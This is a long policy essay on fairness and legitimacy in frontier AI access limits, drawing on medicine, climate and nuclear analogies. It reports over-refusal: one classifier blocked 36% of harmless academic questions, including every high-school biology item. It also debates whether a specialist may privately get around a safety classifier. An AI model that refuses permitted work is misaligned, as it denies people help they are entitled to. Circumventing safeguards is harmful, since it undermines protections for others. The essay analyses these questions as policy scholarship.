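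Poor countries suffer from both problems at once. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated that eight countries, including India, Kenya and Brazil, had about 1.5 million infections in 2019 that resisted carbapenems, a group of powerful hospital antibiotics. It estimated that only 6.9% of the patients got a suitable drug. When a hospital in Nairobi can't obtain the newest antibiotics, its patients suffer and stay infectious for longer, and the shortage doesn't conserve the drugs for anyone.

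WHO sorts antibiotics into groups. It wants the Access group, which carries less risk of resistance, to be widely available, and the Reserve group to be used only as a last resort. In 2024 governments agreed to aim for the Access group to make up at least 70% of human antibiotic use by 2030. This approach restricts some antibiotics for patients everywhere and asks governments to supply more of the others, which is fairer than asking for less antibiotic use in places that have none.

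The argument for saving AI models for the most important uses is weaker than the one for saving antibiotics, because a model doesn't become less effective with use.

### Delaying a model

Patients can also lose out when a developer refuses nobody but builds its next model later. The delays that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 are the clearest example so far. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision. Lotz reports that Anthropic has also paused some model launches. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

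Amodei has personal reasons to take seriously the harm of delaying new treatments. He began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), and his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants to slow its development because he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

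The delays announced so far are much shorter than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, though the estimate is probably slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day waiting period would put off superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, by 37 days. Researchers lose little while they wait because they can use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other.

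About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses this figure to show the harm of waiting. Multiplying it by the number of days in each delay gives the maximum number of lives lost.

| Delay | Days by which powerful AI arrives later | Deaths in the world during those days |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, as Lifland models it | 2 to 3 | 340,000 to 510,000 |
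| 14-day wait after every new model, as Gould and Bostock model it | 37 | 6.3 million |
| Six weeks in which all AI progress stopped | 42 | 7.1 million |
| 60-day wait after every new model, as Gould and Bostock model it | 126 | 21.4 million |

The true losses are almost certainly far lower. The last column assumes that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, including deaths in wars and car crashes. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human-level ability would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. If trial sites are already full, a drug that a laboratory discovers six weeks later may spend six weeks less in the queue. Other companies' models may also make up for the delay, since not all of Anthropic's rivals have stopped.

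Some patients could also lose more than the table shows. A laboratory that depends on the next Claude for one project may wait the full six weeks, even if AI as a whole is delayed by only three days. Drug researchers whose questions Anthropic's classifiers already block would lose less, because they might not have been able to use the new model anyway.

### Bostrom's argument for not waiting long

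Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may want to wait for a better surgeon, but he might die while waiting.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everybody, launching it immediately gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, *x* would have to be below about 33%.

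The calculation compares only launching now with never launching, so it doesn't mean that Bostrom would accept a 97% risk. When he allows for waiting, the best date depends on how fast safety work reduces the danger. If the danger is already low, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents. If it is high, the best delay is usually a few years. The wait is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small, or very slow, because people would die during the delay for hardly any improvement in safety.

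Bostrom also expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the powerful system itself, so he would move quickly until it exists and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. By that reasoning, Anthropic put its longest delay at the less useful time, before training. Its 14-day wait comes after training but covers only research on making models more capable. Amodei could reply that a company must secure its computers before training, because a thief would use stolen weights without waiting for the safety work.

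Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier dates for launching advanced AI, because they have less to lose and are less likely to survive the wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay. But this depends on the worst off getting the cures. Twelve years after RotaShield's withdrawal, no low-income country had a rotavirus vaccine in its national programme. If a cure took as long to reach Malawi, a Malawian who was gravely ill today would gain nothing from its reaching Boston a few weeks sooner, but she would run the same risk as everyone else if the AI went wrong. Bostrom sets aside the question of which people or countries would benefit most.

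Critics have other objections. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds Bostrom's position abhorrent, and also thinks the far shorter delays that Anthropic has announced are hopelessly inadequate. The surgical comparison also leaves out consent, since a heart patient chooses his own operation but a healthy 20-year-old who would rather wait can't decline superintelligence. And Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now. If the interests of future generations count as well, a much longer delay could be worthwhile, as Bostrom has argued in earlier work. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he offers the narrower view only as part of a fuller one.

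Even on the narrower view, a short delay needs to reduce the risk only slightly to be justified. If all AI progress stopped for six weeks and every death in that time were preventable, the delay would result in 7.1 million deaths, about one for every 1,150 people. It would still be justified if it lowered the chance of everybody dying by more than 0.09 percentage points. If it postponed the benefits by only three days, 0.006 points would be enough. Nobody can measure changes that small, but anyone who thinks the danger is as high as 10% should find it easy to believe that six weeks of serious safety work could reduce it by that much. It would be harder to believe if the company spent the six weeks badly or if a less careful rival used them to take the lead.

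### People who are ill now

The American economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money to save one little girl who needs an operation, but will hardly notice a few more deaths caused by underfunded hospitals. RotaShield's few dozen surgical patients were known victims, like the girl. The children who died of diarrhoea because they had no vaccine were statistical victims, like the hospital patients, since nobody can say which of them the vaccine would have saved. An official who considers only known victims will nearly always be too cautious.

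With AI delays, both groups are partly statistical. A woman with an incurable cancer is an identifiable person who knows she is running out of time, but nobody can know whether she will die because of a delay. Suppose a disease kills 100 people a day and AI will one day produce a cure. A three-day delay would kill the 300 people who die between the date the cure would have arrived and the date it does. Everyone else with the disease would either die before the cure could have arrived or live to be treated. Amodei's father died a few years too early to be cured, so a cure that came six weeks sooner would not have saved him.

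Some philosophers would still give her claim extra weight. They compare the strongest complaint that any one person could make against a policy, and someone who is otherwise sure to die has a stronger complaint than someone facing a one-in-a-million risk of a pandemic. But a six-week delay only slightly reduces her already small chance of being cured, so her complaint against the delay is much weaker than her need for a cure would suggest. Her complaint is also weaker because a catastrophe would kill her too.

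Her illness therefore gives her a claim on how a company uses a delay, but not a veto over it. Amodei writes that pacing mustn't be "an empty exercise", and if Anthropic improved nothing in those six weeks, patients would have waited for nothing. The company could tell them what it had achieved by January, without publishing details that would help a thief. It also has a duty to end the delay once the reason for it has gone.

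People who are ill in poor countries have a much larger claim to medicines that already exist. At the commission's price of $2.40 a person, basic palliative care for the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries would cost about $1.7 billion a year. That care would relieve pain even if the next AI model were delayed by several months, and there is no safety argument against providing it.

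## Does uneven precaution weaken the legitimacy of safety measures?

A limit can be badly unfair and still work. In many countries, patients go without morphine even though doctors and pharmacists obey every rule about it. Some critics of uneven AI limits go further and argue that a limit which exempts the powerful has no authority over everyone else, or that people will stop respecting it.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to make rules and penalize people for breaking them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An unfair limit on AI could therefore lack moral authority while everybody obeys it, or have authority while people evade it.

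### The duty of fair play

In 1955 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who have restricted themselves under a shared set of rules have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. If a village agrees to stop watering gardens during a drought, for example, a man who waters his at night takes advantage of his neighbours, because their restraint keeps the wells full. John Rawls called the obligation to show such restraint the duty of fair play. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he held that it applies only if the scheme is just and the person has accepted its benefits voluntarily.

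A virologist who tricks a model into answering a forbidden question is a little like a free rider, since other people's restraint helps protect her from a pandemic. But it is doubtful that she owes them the same restraint. For Rawls, a duty of fair play requires that the scheme be just and that the person have accepted its benefits voluntarily. A scheme that leaves most of the burden on a few professions may not be just, and nobody asked the virologist whether she wanted the protection, which she cannot decline.

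Robert Nozick thought the second problem was fatal. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. Nozick argued that a man who has enjoyed the broadcasts need not give up a day when his turn comes, because he never agreed to the scheme. The American political theorist George Klosko replied that some benefits, such as defence against attack, are so important that we may presume nearly everybody wants them. He argued that people who receive such benefits owe their share even if they never agreed to the scheme, as long as the benefits are worth the burden and the scheme shares both fairly.

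Klosko's reply seems right about pandemics, but it makes the virologist's duty depend on a fair division of the burden. If she bears far more than her share and nobody offers to help, she has good reason to deny that fair play binds her.

Hart's principle also gives the specialists whom a limit restricts a claim on others, because the right he describes belongs to the people who have submitted to restrictions. They can say that everyone the limit protects, including the large companies it exempts, should do their part too. Those it doesn't restrict can contribute money or help instead, since there may be no point in restricting them as well.

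Even if a limit were very unfair, it would be wrong for her to post a way around the classifier online. Strangers could use it to hurt people, and her duty not to endanger them doesn't depend on who shares the burden. At most, the unfairness excuses her for getting around the classifier privately to get a harmless answer. Her contract with the developer may still forbid that, though a contract carries less moral weight when hardly anyone else sells the same thing.

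### A lower bar than justice

Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, ask when a body such as the World Trade Organization has the right to make rules for the world. They argue that the consent of governments isn't enough to give it that right, because many governments are undemocratic and a poor country can hardly stay out of world trade. They also argue that the right can't depend on global democracy, which isn't feasible because there is no worldwide public to take part in it.

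"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) deliberately sets the standard for legitimacy below justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and progress towards it needs working institutions, so withholding support from every unjust institution would be self-defeating. Critics of a legitimate but flawed institution should try to reform it before they reject it.

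In their account, an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect the least controversial human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide as well, and behave as it claims to. Outsiders need enough information to check whether it meets these conditions and some way to contest its goals. The more of these conditions an institution meets, the stronger its claim to obedience.

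The standard was not designed for a company that mostly declines to sell something, but Keohane has since adapted it to situations that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. That fairly describes decisions about frontier AI that affect the whole world. The table applies the standard to Anthropic's own limits and to the US order of June 2026.

| Standard | Anthropic's own limits | The June 2026 order |
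|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent of democratic states | Not sought, though a state could ban the product | Allies had no say |
| Respect for basic human rights | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits that no feasible alternative provides | Likely for the most dangerous biology, unlikely for harmless questions | Doubtful, if eight other models could produce the same exploit |
| Conduct that matches declared aims | Mostly, apart from the plan to weaken some answers secretly | Doubtful, because anger at the company seems to have played a part |
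| Information for outsiders and a way to contest | Published rules and some figures, but the company judges complaints itself | A confidential notice, and no right of appeal |

Neither the order nor Anthropic's classifiers have strong consent from the people they affect. The order had some democratic backing, since American voters can replace the government that issued it, but a bank in Seoul had no vote on it. Buchanan and Keohane think democracies go wrong here, because a government that answers to its own public tends to disregard outsiders. Anthropic's customers have no vote on its classifiers.

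Unequal treatment alone doesn't make an institution illegitimate, but it counts heavily against one when it contradicts the institution's own reasons. Buchanan and Keohane cite the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. Giving a hospital's security team a dangerous AI capability while refusing it to an anonymous stranger fits the purpose of a safety limit. Admitting a careless bank while turning away a careful small firm would not, and the small firm could then reasonably doubt that the limit was about safety.

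They also warn against what they call duty dumping, or deciding that an institution must do something merely because it has the means and nobody else is doing it. Anthropic could afford to send specialists to clinics in Malawi, but that doesn't make its limits illegitimate until it does. In an emergency, an institution that fails to meet a standard or two may still deserve support if the alternative is grim and it is willing to correct its failings. This helps the developers' case, because no international body could take over their decisions tomorrow, but it helps less with faults they could fix themselves.

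### Secret criteria

One such fault is secrecy about who gets access and why. Buchanan and Keohane argue that holding someone to account requires a standard, information about whether they met it, and a way to sanction them if they didn't. If the standard is secret, outsiders can't judge whether it was met and so have no basis for sanctions.

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order, the White House published an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for the US government to preview certain advanced AI models before any other partner. The threshold that determines which models are covered is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models and evaluate them, but under powers set out in published law. RUSI also reports that some security researchers in companies' own programmes don't understand what kind of access they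 have been given or how much they may test.

Officials have some good reasons for secrecy. A threshold may rest on intelligence that would expose a source if disclosed, and describing precisely what a classifier looks for would help an attacker evade it. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm, and ask only for a strong presumption in its favour that a good reason can override.

These reasons don't justify all of the secrecy, though. An attacker learns very little from how many honest questions a classifier blocks, or from the grounds on which a firm can appeal. Pravin Kaushal argues in The Wire that a safeguard with an unknown error rate is "not a safeguard but a claim". That is a bit too strong, since a safeguard can work even if nobody publishes its errors, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to someone buying a used car from a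 seller who won't let a mechanic look at it. The buyer is right to suspect the worst, even if the car is fine.

### Does fair treatment make people obey?

The second claim is about behaviour, and the psychologist Tom Tyler did the best-known work on it. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and fear of getting caught mattered less. Their view of the police and courts depended mainly on whether officials had listened to them, treated them politely and seemed neutral.

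Later surveys of New Yorkers compared fair procedure with other things that might make the police seem legitimate, including how well they fought crime and how fairly they distributed help. Fair procedure mattered most for both white and minority residents. If that carries over to AI, a freelancer who is refused access to a restricted capability may be less bothered that a bank got access than that nobody read her application or gave her a reason.

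*The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing* (Tyler et al., 2015) argues that decades of relying mainly on punishment left the police with an unsolved problem of public trust. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (Tyler and Mentovich, 2023) adds that threats can weaken people's own commitment to a rule.

Most of this evidence comes from asking people about their attitudes and behavior, so it is hard to tell which causes which. People who often break the law, for example, may come to resent the police because of it. In pooled results from 64 studies, people who reported fair treatment were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate were more likely to comply. In the studies that followed people over time, however, fair treatment had no reliable direct link with compliance. Nagin and Telep reviewed the newer research in *Procedural justice and legal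 compliance* and still found no good evidence that teaching officials to treat people fairly makes the public more law-abiding.

In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 120 high-crime places in three American cities to officers who had taken a five-day course in fair treatment or to officers who hadn't. Where the trained officers worked, crime fell by 14% compared with the other places, and arrests fell by more than 60%. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people, but no more likely to think the police legitimate. So if fair treatment reduced crime, it probably didn't do so by making the police seem more legitimate.

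*The Limits of Procedural Justice* also makes the moral objection that a tactic needs scrutiny even if it wins compliance. A warm, well-written refusal might satisfy a biologist whose question a classifier should never have blocked. The developer would then have gained legitimacy in the sociological sense without deserving it.

### Support for climate policies

Police officers deal with people face to face, unlike a classifier. Surveys about climate policy offer a closer comparison to AI limits in one respect, because they cover rules that protect everyone but burden some people more than others.

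Data from 89 samples in 33 countries, covering almost 120,000 people, show a similar pattern. Of 15 factors, the best predictors of support for a climate tax or law were the beliefs that it is fair and that it works. Knowledge about climate change and demographic traits such as age were weak predictors.

In *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2022) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries about a carbon tax with cash payments, a ban on petrol and diesel cars, and a programme of green infrastructure. They estimated how much of the variation in support each of the respondents' beliefs explained.

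| Belief about the policy or the government | Share of variation in support explained |
|---|---|
| My own household would lose | 14.5% |
| It would reduce emissions | 14.0% |
| It would reduce pollution | 10.1% |
| People on low incomes would lose | 8.3% |
| I trust the government | 1.6% |

People cared whether a policy was hard on the poor, but they cared more about whether it worked and what it would do to them. Answers about whether a policy was fair had a correlation of 0.89 with support for it, so high that many people may have been giving the same opinion twice. People may also adjust their beliefs to suit a policy they already like. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues checked for this by paying some Americans for correct answers, and the links between beliefs and support hardly changed.

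Two of their other results are relevant to exemptions. In rich countries, 61% said that seeing the well-off change their behaviour would matter a lot or a great deal in getting them to live more sustainably. People also tended to prefer bans to taxes, perhaps because the rich can pay a tax and carry on. An AI limit that a large bank can escape by filling in forms looks somewhat similar, even when the forms serve a purpose.

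Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also showed short videos to randomly chosen respondents. A video about the damage from climate change made people more willing to sign a petition or give money, but barely changed their views on policy. A video explaining how the policies worked and who would gain or lose increased support for them. An AI developer that wants people to accept its limits might therefore do better to show that the limits work than to describe a hypothetical epidemic.

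Compensation doesn't reliably win public support, however. In 2019 Canada's federal government introduced a carbon tax in several provinces and returned the money to residents, so that about 80% of households got back more than they paid. A year later, support in Ontario was within two percentage points of its level before the tax. Only 55% of people there realised they had received a rebate. When some people in Ontario and Saskatchewan saw the true amount of their rebate on a copy of their own tax return, their support didn't change, and they became more likely to think they were losing money. This effect was strongest among Conservative voters, whose party opposed the tax.

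Switzerland returns part of its carbon tax as a discount on health insurance, but 85% of people surveyed there didn't know this. Telling them slightly raised support for the existing tax, but not for a higher one. So credits for biologists might be fair without increasing their support for the limits, especially if they don't notice the credits on their bills.

### The nuclear bargain

Support for a tax in a survey doesn't show that people will obey a rule for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a better test of whether people and states will accept unequal rules for a long time. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises never to get one and accepts inspections. In return, the treaty provides for help with peaceful nuclear technology,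 and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them. By most measures, it has worked. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today only nine do, and about 190 states have joined the treaty. South Africa dismantled the six weapons it had built and joined in 1991. In 1995, after 25 years under these unequal rules, the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

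The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. The weapons are difficult and expensive to make, and many countries that could have built them, such as Germany and Japan, had American protection. Members also gain from each other's restraint, since a country that gives up the bomb has less to fear if its neighbours do too.

India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and called it discriminatory, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, a leading Indian politician, described the system as "nuclear apartheid". But India also had a security reason, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. Pakistan stayed out because India did. Israel, surrounded by hostile states, has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Resentment of the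 treaty's unequal terms does not seem to have been decisive for any of these countries, though it gave India a respectable argument.

Resentment has shown up more among the members that stayed. Many complain that the five have been slow to disarm, although the world's stockpile has shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nuclear powers has joined it. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology, led by the United States, agreed to allow nuclear trade with India even though it had never joined the older treaty. That annoyed countries that had given up the weapons and kept their word.

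The nuclear case is encouraging for AI in that states will accept a very unequal rule for half a century if they agree to it, get something in return and can complain about it at regular meetings. So far, AI limits offer foreign countries none of these things. AI limits are also easier for a single holdout to defeat. A country that builds a bomb doesn't give one to every other country, but a developer that publishes the parameters of a dangerous model makes it available to everyone.

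### Are people leaving the restricted models?

A classifier blocks a question whether or not the user respects the restriction, so disobeying AI limits is different from evading taxes. Users can lend out a vetted account, lie on an application, publish a way around the safeguards or switch to a model without any. Governments can build their own models or refuse to restrict open-weight ones.

For some limits, a small loss of goodwill could matter a great deal. Suppose 100,000 honest specialists run into a limit, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of getting annoyed enough to find and publish a workaround. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63% per year. If unfair treatment doubled each person's chance, the total would rise to 86%, and if better treatment halved it, the total would fall to 39%. Fairness alone can do little, though, since even at 39% a year somebody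 will probably publish a workaround within two years.

Open-weight models are popular. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that by August 2025 developers had shared about 338,000 modified versions of Mistral, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. RUSI reports that Qwen has become the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. But all those modified versions appeared before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its classifiers, so those classifiers can't have prompted them. People also choose open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable, and usable without sending private data to another company.

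Limits have sent some people to other models. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model during a break-in, and Bede Constantinides found open-weight models that answered a question Opus 5.5 had refused. But both needed an answer and would have looked elsewhere even if the developer had refused everyone, so these cases don't show that unfairness drives people away.

The evidence about governments has the same weakness. RUSI argues that restricting access makes countries in the Global South more reluctant to rely on American models, and that this may increase China's influence. National model projects fit that argument, but governments also want models that handle their own languages and create jobs at home. In February 2026 more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which Kaushal describes as rejecting the idea that a handful of states or corporations should hold AI capability.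 That was two months before Mythos Preview, so resentment about concentration already existed before the limits could add to it.

General surveys of trust can't settle the question either. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Trust was therefore higher where access is usually worse. But the survey came before the strictest limits, and its questions were about AI in general.

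A convincing test would compare people who lost the same ability but had different reasons to think the loss unfair. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's approved list separated some American security firms from similar firms abroad. If the foreign firms moved to open-weight models faster, and stayed there after access returned, that would be decent evidence that unequal treatment drives people away. However, some of them might have moved because they feared another cut-off, not because they thought the treatment unfair.

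### When people put up with inequality

People often accept unequal limits. Patients don't resent surgeons for having access to operating theatres, and hardly anyone objects when health workers get a scarce vaccine first. Such rules are easy to explain, they follow from people's jobs, and those who wait get their turn. Project Glasswing had some of these qualities. Anthropic explained why it was starting with makers of widely used software, and the project grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. A firm that has to wait until the autumn is in a very different position from one that will never be eligible, even if neither has access in June.

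The June order was also temporary, but nobody outside the government knew that at the time, and people can't be patient about a delay with no stated end. Lutnick kept the power to impose another delay.

Applying a limit equally doesn't make people accept it if it seems pointless. Kaushal writes that the complaints he hears about AI are specific, such as a model refusing a school question about mitochondria or a company changing the terms of a contract. For the second, he cites Anthropic storing traffic from its strongest model for 30 days, even for business customers who had negotiated that it would store nothing. Neither complaint is about somebody else getting a better deal. Both fit the climate surveys, in which respondents cared more about whether a policy worked and how it affected them than about whether it hurt the poor.

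Developers can also argue that a disaster would destroy far more trust than unfair access would. The history of nuclear power supports this argument. After Chernobyl in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear energy and their country closed its reactors. After Fukushima in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, although none had failed. If one careless company's model helped somebody start an epidemic, the careful companies would probably suffer too.

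How far protecting public trust justifies strict limits depends on the odds of a disaster as well as the size of the loss. Suppose a disaster would cut public trust in AI by 40 percentage points, and a set of limits lowers the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. The limits then save an average of 0.4 points of trust a year. If they annoy people enough to lower trust by 2 points a year, they reduce trust overall. They would still be worth having for the lives they protect, which is a better argument for them than public trust.

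The danger of an accident also doesn't justify keeping unfair parts of the limits that add no safety. Anthropic has already corrected some of Opus 5.5's false alarms with almost no measured loss of safety. Telling rejected applicants why they failed, or letting them appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision, wouldn't make an epidemic more likely.

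## Which arrangements would share the costs more fairly?

A right of appeal is one of the cheapest proposals for sharing the costs of AI limits more fairly. Other proposals would change who vets users, who gets access to a new capability first, how long a limit lasts, or who compensates the people it hurts. Most have not been put into practice, though biology and medicine have tried parts of them.

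### Published error rates and appeals

A developer could publish how often its classifier blocks harmless questions in each subject and language, and let an outside auditor check the figures. Anyone whose question was blocked could ask for a person to review it. The developer would pay for this, and the main beneficiaries would be people blocked by mistake, such as students and nurses.

Outsiders have already done some auditing. In June 2026 a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Claude Fable 5, whose classifier blocked 43 of them (36%). The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable's classifier blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics or philosophy. A biology teacher can therefore learn very little from Anthropic's average for all users, which is fewer than 5% of sessions.

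The test was small, and Anthropic retrained the classifier in August. A developer can change a classifier at any time without changing the model, so auditors would have to repeat their tests every few months.

An auditor has to measure both false positives and the dangerous questions that get through, as BioTIER does. Publishing the false positives is fairly safe, but a list of the dangerous questions that got through would help an attacker, so the auditor should report those privately.

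A small staff could handle appeals. If a classifier wrongly flags 50,000 questions and users appeal 2% of them, reviewers get 1,000 cases. At 15 minutes each, that is 250 hours, or about six weeks' work for one person. Reviewers should give only general reasons for their decisions, to avoid helping attackers get past the classifier.

At present the companies make the final decisions. OpenAI can end an organisation's trusted access for biology "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Anthropic's decisions on free research credits are "final and binding", which is reasonable for a gift, but the same rule would be harder to defend for access to an ability that hardly anyone else sells.

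Appeals also do little for people whose requests a classifier is designed to block. A virologist would win her appeal only if the reviewer could take into account who she is.

### Vetting by universities, hospitals and governments

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that developers sort answers into categories and ask users for stronger proof of identity or qualifications as the risk rises. A student of vaccines might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape immunity. In Wybitul's example, basic biology needs no proof, instructions for gene editing need an identity check, and answers about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.

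An identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required proof for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. But those queries would include nearly everything that some virologists ask.

Wybitul argues that honest users can only gain if developers ask for credentials solely where they would otherwise refuse, since a user who doesn't want to be checked is no worse off. This is right as long as attackers can't easily borrow or steal credentials. But Wybitul would also let developers ask for credentials before answering some questions they now answer for anyone, because attackers can break a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces. That would put a new burden on honest people, which the safety gain would have to justify.

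Carter and Butchello (2026) work out the checks in more detail for specialised tools, such as models that design proteins, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They ask for less proof from people who use a tool on its host's servers, where the host can watch for unusual patterns of use, than from people who download it.

| Risk of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use it on the host's servers |
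|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to need it |

To show that she is legitimate, a user might need only a working email address and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show that she has a reason, she might also take a video call or present a government ID, and point to her publications. For a specific project, the reviewer might ask for grant papers or call a colleague.

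Carter and Butchello concede that such tests often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, especially in the Global South. They therefore let reviewers accept a reasonable explanation in place of the usual evidence. One of the experts they interviewed wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automated check. People are slower than software and easier to sway, but they can recognise a serious laboratory that has no website.

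Developers can share this work with others. Carter and Butchello favour shared platforms, which could apply the same rules to many tools, and want funders to help pay for hosting them. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities where a certificate isn't available, and approving people by hand in the meantime. A health ministry or university network could go further and vet its scientists once on behalf of all developers. It would have to pay for some of the checking, but its scientists would not have to repeat the paperwork for each company.

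Parts of a shared credential system already exist. Users of GISAID, a database of flu genomes, register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent biosecurity body, to set up tiered access to some sensitive data and tools. But there seems to be no credential that several frontier AI developers accept.

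The main danger is that a body vouching for users could be careless or dishonest. If 200 bodies could vouch for users and each had a 99% chance of doing the job properly, the chance that at least one would fail is about 87%. A government with a secret weapons programme could also vouch for its own weapons scientists. Developers would therefore have to keep monitoring approved users. They could suspend a body that abused its position, but suspending a country's only such body would cut off all of that country's honest scientists, as a nationality ban does.

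Vetting could also cover open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers keep publishing most models but let only credentialed researchers download the most dangerous ones, much as some medical databases restrict access to their data. Other people could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use a model without downloading it. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence reportedly didn't stop Chinese military use of its models.

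This proposal could leave scientists in poor countries without their main substitute for American models. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually be too dangerous for any tier, and think that withholding them from most of the world might be the safest course. If so, vetting through the developer's own servers becomes much more important.

### Early access for the worst defended

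Project Glasswing gave priority to targets that many people depend on. A fairer rule might give more weight to targets that can't protect themselves, such as rural hospitals and small states. The programme moved some way towards this in June, when Anthropic added organisations in power, water and healthcare. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries involved, citing press reports. All 14 are friendly to the United States and none is low-income. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, so outsiders can't tell how many were poorly defended.

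Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. This rule is sensible, because a thief who broke into a hospital's network could use its account, but it excludes the places that most need help. A national or regional emergency team could hold the access instead and scan hospitals' systems for them. The developer could donate the computing power, while governments or aid donors paid the team.

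Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that the bottleneck is now disclosing, verifying and patching flaws rather than finding them. Suppose a scan finds 60 serious flaws in a hospital whose only technician can repair two a week. The repairs would take 30 weeks, during which the hospital would hold a list of its own weaknesses that attackers would want to steal. Five visiting technicians working alongside the first at the same speed would cut the time to five weeks. For such a hospital, early access is worth much more if somebody also pays for repairs.

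### Sharing results instead of access

Claude Security already gives customers Mythos's findings without giving them access to Mythos. A similar service could answer blocked questions in biology. A scientist would send her data to vetted staff at the developer or a public institute, who would run the model and return only the part of the output she needs, which would be less useful to an attacker.

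The service would be expensive if everyone used it. An expert handling four requests a day, 220 days a year, would answer 880 a year. If a million specialists each sent one request a year, the service would need about 1,140 experts, who would cost about $170 million a year at $150,000 each. Most specialists have far more than one question a year, so the service makes more sense for emergencies and for people with no other route.

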